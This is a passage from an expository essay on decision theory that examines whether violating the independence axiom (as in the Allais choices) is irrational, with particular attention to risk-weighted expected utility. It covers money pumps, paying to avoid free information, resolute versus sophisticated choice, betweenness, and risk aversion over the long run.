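The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used a tree of this kind in 1968 to argue against the Allais choices in general. In Allais's second problem, tickets 12–100 pay nothing, but a person who learns that one of tickets 1–11 has come up faces the same choice as in the first problem, between a million and the gamble. If she prefers the gamble at that point, as the REU maximiser above does, she departs from her plan to take A. If she prefers the million, as Savage did, she departs from her plan to take D.

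Raiffa's argument assumes that a rational person carries out her plans and that she values a plan by the final probabilities of its prizes. It also assumes that when she reaches the later choice, she ignores what the other tickets would have paid. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) calls this last assumption Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that she can still reach.

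Hammond generalised the argument in 1988. His main condition, which he called consequentialism, is that the results a person ends up with should depend only on which results are possible, not on the shape of the tree that leads to them. He also required her to choose at any point in a tree as she would if the tree began there. In Allais's problems, she must therefore choose the same way in both trees once one of tickets 1–11 has come up. Consequentialism then requires her to follow the same pattern when she chooses between A and B, and between C and D, in one go, so she must pick either A and C or B and D. Hammond proved that if both conditions hold in every possible tree, a person must have a consistent ranking that satisfies independence, and that adding continuity yields expected utility theory.

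His argument involves no fees, so it does not depend on anyone exploiting her. But his conditions already rule out both ways of handling the tree with foresight. A sophisticated chooser violates consequentialism, because she gets A if she chooses once and for all but B if she chooses after the draw. A resolute chooser, who takes the million because that was her plan, violates the other requirement. Consequentialism also counts a result as possible whenever some sequence of choices would produce it, but a sophisticated chooser can object that A is not open to her because she knows she will not complete the sequence that leads to it.

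### Gustafsson's money pumps

A money pump is a series of offers that leads a person to pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew about all the offers in advance. Gustafsson constructs one against people who violate independence, and the sophisticated chooser's case is an example. This chooser starts with a guaranteed million and knows she may later get the chance to swap it for the gamble. She pays a fee to prevent that offer, although she could have kept the million for free.

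This pump works only if she prefers either the million or the gamble when the later choice arrives. Someone could make the Allais choices and be indifferent at that point, so Gustafsson constructs another pump from the choices of A and D alone. A fair coin decides whether she holds option C (heads) or option B (tails). After the toss, someone will offer to replace C with D, or B with A, in return for 0.004 units. The REU maximiser will accept either offer, because D is worth 0.0079 more to her than C, and A is worth 0.0099 more than B.

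Before the toss, however, she can see that these exchanges don't change her overall chances. A coin flip between C and B gives her a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing. A coin flip between D and A gives her the same chances. She therefore expects to pay 0.004 units for no benefit, and if someone offers to cancel the exchanges in advance for 0.002, she accepts. She could have kept the original arrangement for free by turning down every offer.

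The argument needs these premises:

- She predicts her later choices and takes them into account.
- Decision-Tree Separability holds, so after the toss she ignores how the coin might have landed.
- Whenever she prefers one option to another, there is some fee small enough that she would pay it to get the one she prefers.
- The same chances with a fee are worse than without one.
- It is irrational to pay for what one could knowingly have kept for free.
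- If some preferences would make an otherwise rational person do this in a possible situation, those preferences are irrational.

Buchak accepts a stronger version of the premise about equal chances, so Gustafsson doesn't covertly rule out caution by using it. He also arranges the offers so that no more follow if the person accepts the first one. Many arguments from foresight assume that a person would still trust her own good sense after making an irrational choice, but his doesn't need to.

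Gustafsson uses the imaginary offers to test preferences and does not claim that anyone will make them. Some defenders of the Allais choices miss this last premise when they reply that there are no cunning bookmakers who know everyone's preferences, and that anyone could avoid such bookmakers. In any case, the sophisticated chooser can run into the same difficulty when someone offers her only information.

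### Paying not to know

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser never has reason to refuse free information before making a choice. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, explain his theorem with a $1 bet at even odds on a horse called Red Rum. Suppose a woman thinks the horse has a 50% chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing to her on average. A tipster offers her a free forecast. She thinks he is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and that the horse's chance of winning is 70% if he forecasts a win and 30% if he forecasts a loss. If he forecasts a win, she will bet and gain 40 cents on average. Otherwise she will keep her dollar. Listening first is therefore worth 20 cents to her on average. If she thought the tipster knew nothing, she could ignore him and be no worse off.

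The general proof has the same structure. Let a* be the act she would choose without the information, and let m₁, m₂ and so on be the messages she might receive. Then

P(m₁) max EU(a | m₁) + P(m₂) max EU(a | m₂) + … ≥ P(m₁) EU(a* | m₁) + P(m₂) EU(a* | m₂) + …

The left side is the value of choosing after she learns the message, and the right side is the expected utility of a*. For each message, the best act is at least as good as a*, so the left side can't be smaller.

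Ahmed and Salow compare this with a government that wants to maximise the nation's total income. It cannot lose by giving each state the tax regime that works best there. But if the government also dislikes inequality across the country, choosing the best regime for each state separately may produce a national result it likes less, because this ignores differences between states. An REU maximiser has the same problem, because she also cares about a feature of the whole, and choosing the best act for each message ignores how those acts combine.

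In the Allais tree, the REU maximiser can find out for free whether the ticket is above 11 before she chooses between A and B. If she doesn't look, she takes A, which is worth 1. If she looks, she will gamble whenever one of tickets 1–11 has come up, so looking is worth 0.9901. She would give up as much as 0.0099 units to avoid finding out, the same amount she would give up to remove the later choice.

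Buchak defends such avoidance in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010). She argues that evidence can mislead, and that in some situations the possible gains from looking do not make up for that risk. In the tree, the information is true, but it leads the person to gamble, which loses her $1 million on ticket 1 and wins her $5 million instead of $1 million on tickets 2–11. An expected utility maximiser looks, because a 10% chance of gaining one unit of utility outweighs a 1% chance of losing one. The REU maximiser prefers not to look, because she gives the loss a weight of 0.0199 and the gain only 0.01.

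Many people will still feel that something is wrong with refusing to look at evidence. Buchak has suggested that the fault may lie in how the person forms her beliefs rather than in how she pursues her ends. Ahmed and Salow mention an argument that a defender of risk avoidance can't say this, because someone who is cautious about money may be just as cautious about the accuracy of her beliefs, and evidence can also make her beliefs less accurate.

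### Can expected utility maximisers have reason not to look?

Some philosophers doubt that Good's theorem holds even for people who maximise expected utility. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance tells an observer the hand's position only to within one place. If it points to 53, she learns only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, although it is odd. Whenever the number is even, a glance makes her two-thirds confident that it is odd.

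Now suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is odd, or 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it is even. Without looking, she thinks odd and even are equally likely, so she buys neither bet. If she looks, she will buy the losing bet. She can work this out beforehand, so she should not look, even though looking is free and she maximises expected utility.

One objection is that she would learn "52, 53 or 54" only if the hand pointed to 53, so she could work out exactly where it was. Ahmed and Salow reply that she can't, because she doesn't know exactly what she has learned from a glance. For example, she can't tell whether it ruled out 51 or 54. This description of perception is contested, and they claim only that it is not obviously wrong. But Good's proof assumes that she will receive exactly one of several mutually exclusive messages, and the clock example gives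 reason to doubt this.

The theorem also assumes that a person will revise her beliefs correctly, so someone who expects to misread the evidence may have reason to avoid it. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem also fails for people whose probabilities are imprecise, given plausible theories of how such people should choose.

None of this by itself makes the REU maximiser's refusal reasonable. In the Allais tree, the information is exact, her probabilities are precise and she revises them correctly, so the only one of Good's assumptions she violates is that agents maximise expected utility. But if refusing free information is sometimes rational, her refusal alone doesn't prove that she is irrational. A critic has to explain what is wrong with her reason for refusing, which is the weight she gives to a 1% risk. Ahmed and Salow conclude that the appeal of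 free evidence is not a neutral starting point for defending independence, though they don't say whether rationality requires independence.

In place of Good's theorem, they propose the weaker principle that a rational person makes her act depend on the answer to a question whenever she can do so for free. She need not learn the answer herself. For example, a computer that can read the ticket might carry out her instructions. Having this option can't make her worse off by her own standards, because she could still tell the computer to do the same thing whatever the ticket is.

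The REU maximiser would gladly use such a computer and instruct it to take the million on tickets 1–11. So she is willing to let her act depend on which ticket comes up, but objects to making the choice herself once she knows. An assistant that kept her from making the later choice would protect her as well as not knowing the ticket does.

### Was the better strategy available?

In Briggs's version of the problem, the person gets a bonus of, say, 0.005 units for accepting the information. The sophisticated REU maximiser still refuses the information, because she predicts that she would then gamble, and B with the bonus is worth only 0.9951. She takes A and gets 1. If she had accepted the information and then taken the million, she would have had 1.005 whichever ticket came up.

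Briggs concludes that foresight does not rescue REU theory. Briggs argues that choosing a dominated strategy is irrational because it is worse by the person's own standards and defeats the aim of getting the best results. This argument requires that the better strategy was available to her. Briggs says it was, because she could take each step when its time came, even if she could not choose the whole sequence at any single moment.

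Buchak agrees that choosing a strategy is irrational when an available one dominates it, and she counts the naive chooser as irrational for that reason. But she denies that the better strategy was available to the sophisticated chooser. A sophisticated chooser treats her later choices as facts to predict, much like other people's choices. She can influence them by offering her later self rewards or removing options, but she cannot make them in advance. If that is right, her only options are the ones she can choose now, and accepting the information does not let her ensure that she will take the million afterwards.

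Buchak develops the comparison by giving the two choices to two people with the same utilities and risk function. One decides whether to accept the information and the bonus, and the other learns whether the ticket is above 11 and then chooses. Each does the best she can given what the other will do, but both would prefer the result in which the first accepts and the second takes the million. Game theorists usually say that neither player is irrational in such a case. Buchak thinks that someone who regards a person as a series of separate selves should say the same about the REU maximiser.

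Gustafsson can accept most of this. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he considers the objection that a person with cyclic preferences could not have secured the better result. He grants that her first choice may well be rational given her preferences, but says he is criticising the preferences themselves, because they are why she cannot rely on herself later. The same answer applies to the REU maximiser. It identifies the source of her loss, but it does not show that her preferences are irrational unless rationality requires a person's choices to work well together over time. Buchak's comparison calls that requirement into question.

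The comparison also reveals a drawback for REU maximisers, who may have reason to keep facts from a colleague who shares all their aims and attitudes. In most games with an unfortunate result, the players want different things, but Buchak's two players have the same aims, weight risks in the same way and start with the same probabilities. They come into conflict only because one of them learns more. This can't happen to two expected utility maximisers under the assumptions of Good's theorem, because the first would always want the second to choose with the extra information.

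Buchak concedes that her theory cannot be combined with both sophisticated choice and the view that standards of rationality apply to a person over time. Its defenders can give up that view and say that only the choices at each moment need to be rational. But Buchak suggests that defenders may do better to adopt resolute choice if the stages of one person's life are more closely united than separate people are. A resolute chooser accepts the information and the bonus, sticks to her plan to take the million, and ends up with 1.005 million on every ticket.

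## Can a person rationally stick to a plan she no longer prefers?

A resolute chooser avoids the losses in the Allais tree, but she has to take the million when she seems to prefer the gamble. Once one of tickets 1–11 has come up, the REU maximiser with r(p) = p² values the gamble at 1.65 and the million at 1. Mark Machina and Edward McClennen each explained how she could still reasonably take the million. Machina thought she need not prefer the gamble at that point, while McClennen thought that having adopted the plan can be reason enough to carry it out.

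### Three ways through the tree

In the version with a bonus, she gets 0.005 units for finding out, before she chooses, whether the ticket is above 11. If she is naive, she accepts the information because she means to take the million, but then gambles if one of tickets 1–11 comes up. She ends up following a plan she valued at only 0.9951 at the start. As before, a sophisticated chooser refuses the information and takes the million without the bonus, while a resolute one accepts the information and then takes the million.

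The resolute chooser in this tree keeps to her plan without outside help. In *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, Etchart-Vincent (2002) also counts as resolute someone who wants to drink only a little and relies on outside help to stop. Strictly speaking, though, such help changes the decision problem by adding an option that was not in the original tree.

### Risks already borne

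Raiffa and Hammond assumed that when a person reaches a later choice, she should judge the remaining options as if the decision tree began there. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected this assumption for people who violate the independence axiom. On his view, a risk she has already borne still affects how she should value the remaining options, even if the outcomes she risked didn't occur.

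She therefore ranks each remaining option by the value of the whole lottery that it would complete. Let V be the value she gives to a whole lottery, and let X be something she could take at the later choice. In the first Allais tree she ranks X by

V(11% chance of X, 89% chance of $1 million)

and not by V(X). For the REU maximiser, the million then scores 1 and the gamble 0.9901, exactly as they did before the draw. In the second tree the other 89 tickets pay nothing, so the million scores 0.0121 and the gamble 0.02. She takes the million in the first tree and gambles in the second, and in neither does she want to change her plan.

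Machina supported this with a version of Diamond's example about fairness, in which a mother tosses a coin to decide whether Abigail or Benjamin gets a treat. Suppose Abigail wins. If the mother ignored the toss she had already made, she would want to toss again after every toss and would never hand over the treat. Instead, she sensibly gives it to Abigail, because Benjamin has had his chance.

Gustafsson agrees that the mother is rational but explains her choice differently. The mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it as a favour. Once we describe the outcomes properly, the mother can ignore the rest of the decision tree. This seems right, and if so, the mother's example gives Machina little support in the Allais case. Nobody there is treated fairly or unfairly, so winning a million dollars with ticket 5 is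 the same outcome whatever ticket 50 would have paid.

Machina's view also has the odd consequence that an REU maximiser's choice can depend on prizes she can no longer win. Suppose she reaches the later choice but has forgotten what tickets 12–100 would have paid. She has to look it up before deciding, because she should take the million if they would have paid a million and gamble if they would have paid nothing. REU theory by itself implies only that those tickets matter while they might still come up, so Machina's view requires the further assumption that they matter afterwards.

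### Keeping a plan because one adopted it

McClennen set out the theory of resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. In the Allais tree, his chooser and Machina's behave identically, but they would act differently if they had not expected the later choice. Machina's chooser would still take the million because she has borne the same risks, while McClennen's would gamble because she would have no plan to keep.

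McClennen can point out that resolute people do better by their own standards. The resolute chooser gets 1.005 units on every ticket, while the sophisticated one gets 1. Buchak notes that he argued similarly about groups. Two people who can agree on a joint plan and each do their part can avoid results they both dislike. In her two-person version of the tree, the first person would accept the information and the bonus, and the second would take the million as agreed.

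The philosopher David Gauthier doubted that a person relates to her past self in much the same way as she relates to other people. He thought she must always take other people's concerns seriously, but her own past concerns may stop mattering once she no longer has them. A man who planned at twenty to become a monk has no obligation to follow that plan if he has since lost his faith. But the REU maximiser hasn't lost any of her concerns. She wants the same things and weights risk by the same function before and after the draw. Gauthier himself recommended resolute choice where a sophisticated chooser would do worse than she could have.

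### Gustafsson's dilemma

Gustafsson examines six accounts of resolute choice and rejects them all. A commenter on the forum LessWrong summarizes the main objection as a dilemma. When the resolute chooser takes the million, either she acts against her preference or she has changed it. Acting against it looks irrational, and changing it does not defend the preference she started with.

Suppose first that she still prefers the gamble. Gustafsson assumes that her preferences already cover everything she cares about, including any value she places on loyalty to her plans. So if she prefers the gamble, taking the million doesn't serve her preferences. Gauthier's answer was that the whole plan leaves her better off than she would have been without it. That is true when she adopts the plan, because she couldn't otherwise count on both the bonus and the million. But by the later choice, she has the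 bonus whatever she does, and her only alternative to the million is the gamble, which she values at 0.65 units more.

Suppose instead that adopting the plan makes her prefer the million, as McClennen proposed in 1990. She then takes it willingly and nobody can exploit her. But she escapes by giving up the pattern of preferences that the critics attacked, so Gustafsson counts this as a success for their argument. He adds that changing her preferences is a further option, which the original tree did not include. If we added it with a large enough penalty, she would not choose it. He says the same about plans that make it impossible to deviate. When Odysseus had himself tied to the mast, he chose a different option from sailing past the Sirens untied.

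McClennen later suggested instead, in 1997, that the chooser has a second-order preference for steadfastness that outweighs her wish to gamble. Gustafsson replies that such a preference belongs among her overall preferences, since those are what the axioms of expected utility theory are about. This leads to McClennen's 2009 account, on which she cares how she came by an outcome. She prefers a million reached by keeping her plan to a gamble reached by dropping it. Gustafsson asks why she would care, now that her reasons for making the plan no longer apply, and compares her to someone influenced by sunk costs.

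He admits that he is restricting what a rational person may want, which goes beyond requiring her to be consistent. The restriction is open to doubt, because many people take some pride in finishing what they have started, and it would be harsh to call them all irrational. But the case of a person who wants steadfastness for its own sake does little to support REU theory. If the outcomes include whether she kept her plan, an expected utility maximiser could also want to be steadfast and take the million for that reason.

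On the remaining account, she should keep her plan unless she prefers to drop it. The account therefore can't justify keeping the plan in the Allais tree, where she does prefer to drop it.

### A preference for whole plans

The LessWrong exchange took place under *On The Independence Axiom*, a March 2026 essay that urges readers to give up expected utility theory. The essay at first said that sophisticated choosers were immune to money pumps. After Elliott Thornley objected, its author added a note conceding that sophisticated choosers can pay for what they could have kept for free, and relied on resolute choice instead.

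One reply to the dilemma draws on ergodicity economics, a programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, which ranks gambles by how fast they would make one person's wealth grow if repeated many times. Someone who follows this rule has a preference about the whole path of her wealth over time. On this account, that preference is the same at every step, so she neither acts against it nor changes it.

This is easy to check for a repeated bet. Suppose that she can stake any fraction f of her wealth, at even odds, on an event with a 60% chance. Her wealth grows in each round at an average rate of

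0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

which is highest when she stakes a fifth of it. After a win or a loss, a fifth is still the best stake, so she never wants to leave her plan. But this example doesn't help anyone who violates independence. Her rule amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of her wealth, so she is an expected utility maximiser, and expected utility maximisers don't face the dilemma at all. Another commenter made the point in general terms. To defend resolute choice, one needs a case in which a fresh look at the remaining options would favour leaving the plan and the person rightly keeps to it.

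The author answers that the two rules differ when gains add to wealth instead of multiplying it, and that the right rule can depend on what the other branches of a lottery contain. If so, which gamble a person prefers might depend on a branch she can no longer reach. The REU maximiser could say something similar without ergodicity economics, namely that her preferences were always about whole lotteries and that the million completes the better one. This avoids both sides of the dilemma, but it repeats Machina's position and has the same odd consequence about forgotten prizes. It also means that she never stopped preferring her plan.

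*On The Independence Axiom* has support from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who wrote in 2022 that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that we stop caring about possibilities an observation has ruled out. Dropping that assumption allows for REU theory but doesn't favour it, because someone who chooses among whole plans could still rank them by expected utility.

Buchak gives a different reason for looking at whole plans. If the agent is a person extended through time, she controls a course of action and not just the next step. On this view, sophisticated choice looks strange because a sophisticated chooser treats her later choices as already fixed when she decides what to do now. The philosopher Brian Hedden holds instead that what a person rationally ought to do at a time depends only on her state of mind at that time. If he is right, a plan she made yesterday gives her no reason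 to act today unless she still wants to carry it out.

Buchak doesn't decide between these views. Someone who accepts the first can object that Gustafsson consults the wrong agent, because he considers only the person making the later choice. But the person who made the plan also did so at a single moment, and it isn't obvious why she should speak for her whole life. Buchak allows that the plan might be a compromise between a person's preferences at different times, but Buchak would have to say what a fair compromise is in the Allais tree. The later self can't claim better judgement just because she knows more about the ticket, since the earlier self made her plan for exactly this case. The earlier self can't claim better judgement either.

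### What each defender gives up

Etchart-Vincent restates Hammond's result for a person who has a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of lotteries and who accepts two principles that Raiffa also assumed. One is separability, which means ignoring the parts of a tree she can no longer reach. (Etchart-Vincent calls this consequentialism, a name that Hammond gave to a different condition.) The other is reduction, which means valuing a lottery in stages by the overall chances of its final outcomes. Such a person is dynamically consistent in every tree if and only if she satisfies independence. Anyone who defends the Allais choices must therefore give up dynamic consistency, separability or reduction.

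The economist Uzi Segal gave up reduction. Suppose that the REU maximiser first works out what the later choice is worth to her, which is 1.65, and then treats that value as one of the prizes in the first stage. Before the draw, the plan to gamble is worth

1 + r(0.11) × 0.65 ≈ 1.008

and the plan to take the million is worth 1. She plans to gamble, and she still wants to gamble when the time comes. If the draw happened in a single stage, however, she would choose A over B. Etchart-Vincent finds nothing irrational in this approach, and people do often violate reduction, but it makes it awkward to calculate with probabilities in a tree. It isn't open to Buchak as her theory stands. REU depends only on which prize goes with which ticket, and revealing the ticket in stages doesn't change that.

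The table shows how each chooser handles the tree with the bonus:

| Chooser | Principle given up | What she does if one of tickets 1–11 comes up | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Dynamic consistency | Planned to take the million, but gambles | May pay for changes that cancel out |
| Sophisticated | Dynamic consistency | Has refused the information, so takes the million | Loses the bonus |
| Machina's | Separability | Takes the million | Lets prizes she can no longer win affect her choice |
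| McClennen's | Separability | Takes the million | Acts against her later preference or has to change it |
| Segal's | Reduction | Gambles, as planned | Values the same final chances differently when they come in stages |

Etchart-Vincent counts a chooser as dynamically consistent only if she carries out the plan she most prefers. The sophisticated chooser gives up dynamic consistency in this sense because she never adopts that plan, though she carries out whatever plan she does adopt.

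None of these consequences is a contradiction. Losing a small bonus in a contrived decision tree is perhaps the easiest to accept, if one agrees with Hedden that rationality concerns one moment at a time. A defender who thinks a person's choices should be coherent over time has to give up separability or reduction, and then explain why prizes that are out of reach, or the number of stages in a draw, should matter.

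### Sorting people in the laboratory

Economists have also asked which kind of chooser people actually are, and *Naive, resolute or sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito 2007) reports a laboratory experiment on the question. It is hard to test because an experimenter can't see the plan a subject has in mind, and the subject's first move may not reveal it. A sophisticated chooser, for example, won't start on the plan she likes best if she expects to abandon it later.

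Etchart-Vincent describes a way around this. The experimenter gives the subject a second version of the tree, in which she must commit to every choice before the draw, and compares her choices in the two versions. If they differ, she is dynamically inconsistent. The experimenter could also offer to remove the later choice for a small fee, to tell a naive subject from a sophisticated one. A sophisticated subject who wants the million would pay, while a naive one would see no need to and would later gamble.

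Even a careful test of this kind can misclassify people. A subject who takes the million in both versions may be resolute, or she may be an expected utility maximiser who prefers the million, as Savage did. The experimenter therefore has to check that she also makes the Allais choices. Machina's chooser would also look resolute unless the later choice came as a surprise. Segal's chooser would look naive to an experimenter who compared the tree with a lottery drawn in a single stage, even though she gambles exactly as she planned. Etchart-Vincent's second version avoids that mistake by keeping the stages of the draw.

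Even if an experiment sorted everyone correctly, we couldn't infer from the shares which way of choosing is rational. Buchak and Gustafsson agree that a naive chooser goes wrong, and neither would have to reconsider if most people turned out to be naive. A large share of resolute subjects would show that people can keep to plans they no longer prefer, which would answer anyone who thinks resolute choice is psychologically impossible. But Gustafsson denies that people have a good reason to do this, not that they can, and a subject who takes the million because she planned to has not yet given him such a reason.

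## Is risk-weighted expected utility the best alternative to expected utility?

Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, agree with Buchak that expected utility theory forbids reasonable caution, but think she replaced it with the wrong theory. They object that REU makes people care about coin tosses that should not matter to them, and that it treats bets for loose change the same as bets for millions.

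### Tossing a coin between equals

Suppose that the REU maximiser with r(p) = p² can have 0.25 units of utility for certain, or an even chance of 1 unit and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth r(0.5) × 1, or 0.25, so she is indifferent. A friend offers to toss a coin to decide which of the two she gets. She would then have a 1/4 chance of 1 unit, a 1/2 chance of 0.25 and a 1/4 chance of nothing, which is worth

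r(0.75) × 0.25 + r(0.25) × 0.75 ≈ 0.141 + 0.047 = 0.1875

She would give up as much as 0.0625 units to avoid the toss, although she likes both results equally. By contrast, a risk-inclined person with r(p) = √p is indifferent between the same gamble and a sure 0.71 but values a toss between them at 0.76.

The betweenness axiom rules out both attitudes, because it requires a lottery over two options to rank between them. If a person is indifferent between the options, she must be indifferent to the lottery too. Betweenness is the independence axiom restricted to cases where the third lottery is one of the two she is comparing, so she can keep it and give up the rest of independence. But no choice of r lets her do this, because, as Chew and Epstein (1989) note, expected utility is the only rank-dependent theory that satisfies betweenness.

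Williamson and Bottomley consider betweenness a compelling norm that philosophers have overlooked. Much of its appeal is the same as that of Samuelson's argument for independence, because however the coin lands, she gets something she values at 0.25. Buchak could reply that the toss takes away her guarantee of 0.25 and halves her chance of the full unit, and that she gives half the chance only a quarter of the weight. This explains why she prefers either option to the toss, but the preference has an awkward consequence. If she can't decide between the two options and expects to pick one on a whim, she already faces what amounts to a coin toss, so she has reason to pay someone to choose for her.

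*Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994) reports widespread violations of betweenness in experiments, though they were less systematic when subjects saw the mixture as a two-stage lottery. In that form it may be easier to notice that every result of the first stage leads to something equally good. Segal's chooser, who works backwards through the stages, would value the toss at 0.25.

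### Weights on outcomes instead of ranks

Williamson and Bottomley prefer weighted-linear utility, a theory that goes back to Chew and MacCrimmon in 1979. According to HET Website's *Alternative Expected Utility*, it was among the first theories with axioms designed to produce the Allais choices. Each outcome has a utility u and also a positive weight w, and the value of a lottery is

WLU(L) = [p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)]

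If all the weights are equal, the formula gives expected utility. A cautious person gives bad outcomes more weight than good ones. The formula satisfies betweenness because a coin toss between two lotteries averages their numerators and their denominators. If both lotteries have a ratio of 0.25, so does the coin toss between them.

To see how the theory handles the Allais choices, let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 0.9 and 1. An expected utility maximiser with these utilities narrowly prefers B to A, and also prefers D to C. Now suppose that getting nothing has a weight of 2 and either prize has a weight of 1:

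- A: 0.9
- B: (0.89 × 0.9 + 0.10) / (0.99 + 0.02) = 0.901 / 1.01 ≈ 0.892
- C: (0.11 × 0.9) / (0.11 + 1.78) = 0.099 / 1.89 ≈ 0.0524
- D: 0.10 / (0.10 + 1.80) = 0.10 / 1.90 ≈ 0.0526

She chooses A and D. The extra weight on the outcome of getting nothing lowers the value of B by about 1% and doesn't change the value of A, but it lowers the values of C and D by nearly equal proportions.

The weights can also depend on the stakes, as Armendt wanted. In his two gambles, the chooser wins or loses 10 units, or wins or loses a billion. If the probability of winning is p, a weighted-linear chooser prefers the gamble to staying at 0 when p/(1 − p) is greater than the weight of the loss divided by the weight of the gain. If the two weights are nearly equal at 10 units, but a loss of a billion weighs 99 times as much as a gain of a billion, she accepts the small gamble at any probability much above 50%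 and the large one only above 99%.

But she can't be very cautious about both. Suppose she is almost certain to lose a billion units, with a tiny chance of ending up at x instead, where x is either −10 or +10. That chance adds value in proportion to w(x) × (x + 1 billion). If −10 had 10% more weight than +10, she would prefer the chance of −10 to the same chance of +10, which violates dominance. To avoid this, the two weights must agree to within about two parts in a hundred million. A weighted-linear chooser whose scale of outcomes includes torture must therefore be almost risk-neutral about small bets measured in utility.

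Her preferences also don't settle what her utilities and weights are. For the person who made the Allais choices above, utilities of 0, 0.947 and 1 with weights of 1, 0.95 and 1 rank every lottery over the three prizes exactly as the original numbers did. In the original description, winning nothing counts double, while in the new one it has the same weight as winning $5 million. Buchak's theorem, by contrast, gives each person a single risk function and utilities that are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Someone with an independent measure of how good the outcomes are can set this problem aside, but anyone who has to infer utilities from choices cannot.

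Like weighted-linear utility, a well-known theory that Faruk Gul proposed in 1991 keeps betweenness (discussed in Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2020, *An Explicit Representation for Disappointment Aversion and Other Betweenness Preferences*). Gul's theory gives extra weight to outcomes worse than the gamble's own value, so the value appears on both sides of the equation.

### Samuelson's bet

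The other complaint is about how REU applies to a whole life. Samuelson offered a colleague a coin flip between winning $200 and losing $100. The colleague refused because a single flip was too risky, but said he would accept a hundred. A hundred flips win $5,000 on average, with well under a 0.5% chance of an overall loss.

Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser can't refuse a single bet but accept a series of 100 if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. Whatever happened in the first 99 flips, he would rather skip the last one, so he prefers 99 flips to 100. By the same reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

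REU allows both preferences. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, works out the example for someone who values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p²:

| Number of bets | REU of the series | REU per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$25 | −$25 |
| 2 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 100 | about $4,155 | about $41.50 |

He refuses one or two bets and accepts three or more. With this risk function, the REU of a gamble is what he would get on average if he played it twice and kept the worse result. Two plays of a single bet often differ by $300, but two series of a hundred bets usually end within a few thousand dollars of each other, so keeping the worse series reduces the value per bet only slightly. As the series gets longer, the value per bet approaches $50, which is what an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would assign. (Thoma gives the REU of a hundred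 bets as $4,004.56, but the formula yields about $4,155. The difference doesn't affect her argument.)

Thoma turns this apparent success for REU into an objection. People rarely choose a hundred gambles at once, but they do face them one after another. Each morning someone may choose between cycling, which always takes the same time, and a train that may be late or early. At lunch she may choose between reliably bland food and a restaurant that may be great or awful. Suppose these gambles have the same utilities as Samuelson's bet. If she plans two mornings together, she cycles on both, but if she plans three, she takes the train on all of them. If she plans two mornings and one lunch together, she takes the train both mornings and chooses the risky restaurant.

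A resolute chooser who plans for all her future gambles will therefore accept nearly every favourable small one, just as an expected utility maximiser would. Thoma argues that the chooser should plan this way, based on James Joyce's principle that a decision about a small part of one's life is rational only if one is justified in thinking that one would decide the same way after considering everything relevant. For an REU maximiser, every other risk she will face is relevant. A sophisticated chooser who knows that there will be exactly a hundred bets refuses them all, but Thoma thinks he may also accept such bets if he never knows which will be the last.

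### The Allais choices in a whole life

Adding the rest of a person's life can also undo the Allais choices, which involve large stakes. Take the REU maximiser with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and suppose that there is an even chance, whatever ticket comes up, that her health will turn out one unit better. This is the same difference as the one between nothing and $1 million. Her four options are now worth:

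- A: 1 + r(0.5) = 1.25
- B: r(0.995) + r(0.545) + r(0.05) ≈ 1.29
- C: r(0.555) + r(0.055) ≈ 0.311
- D: r(0.55) + r(0.10) + r(0.05) = 0.315

She now takes B and D, like an expected utility maximiser. Taking A no longer guarantees her a good result, because she may still be ill. Making her more cautious doesn't restore the Allais choices in this example. With r(p) = p³ she takes B and C, the reverse of what Allais found, and with r(p) = p⁵ she takes A and C.

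Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that the whole case for REU faces a tension between the examples that make the theory attractive, which treat a gamble as if it were the only uncertain thing in a person's life, and the theory itself, which is meant to apply to all the uncertainty in that life at once. They find that on one natural way of describing the Allais gambles within a whole life, Buchak's model yields risk-seeking preferences.

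A defender could let people consider each gamble separately, or relax the requirement to be resolute. Thoma replies that the theory would then permit too much. A man with the same risk function r could accept all hundred of Samuelson's bets, refuse them all, or accept some and refuse others, depending on how he grouped them. His r would no longer describe a steady trait such as prudence, and it would give him little guidance. The objection seems right unless the defender can say which grouping is correct. REU measures all goals on one scale, so it gives no basis for grouping gambles by goal, such as treating all those a person takes to save for retirement as one group.

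### How long is the long run?

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, accepts that REU with a continuous r approaches risk neutrality in long series of gambles, and offers proofs that this holds even when the gambles differ. But he thinks Thoma overstates how often this matters. If two options have the same average payoff, a risk-avoidant person prefers the safer one however often she repeats the choice. She may also face a few decisions with stakes too high for all her other risks together to average out. Someone who has r(p) = p² and values every dollar equally will refuse a coin flip between winning $2 million and losing $1 million, even if she expects to play a hundred of Samuelson's bets. Choosing a career or starting a war may be such decisions, and a theory that differs from expected utility theory only in these cases would still be a real alternative.

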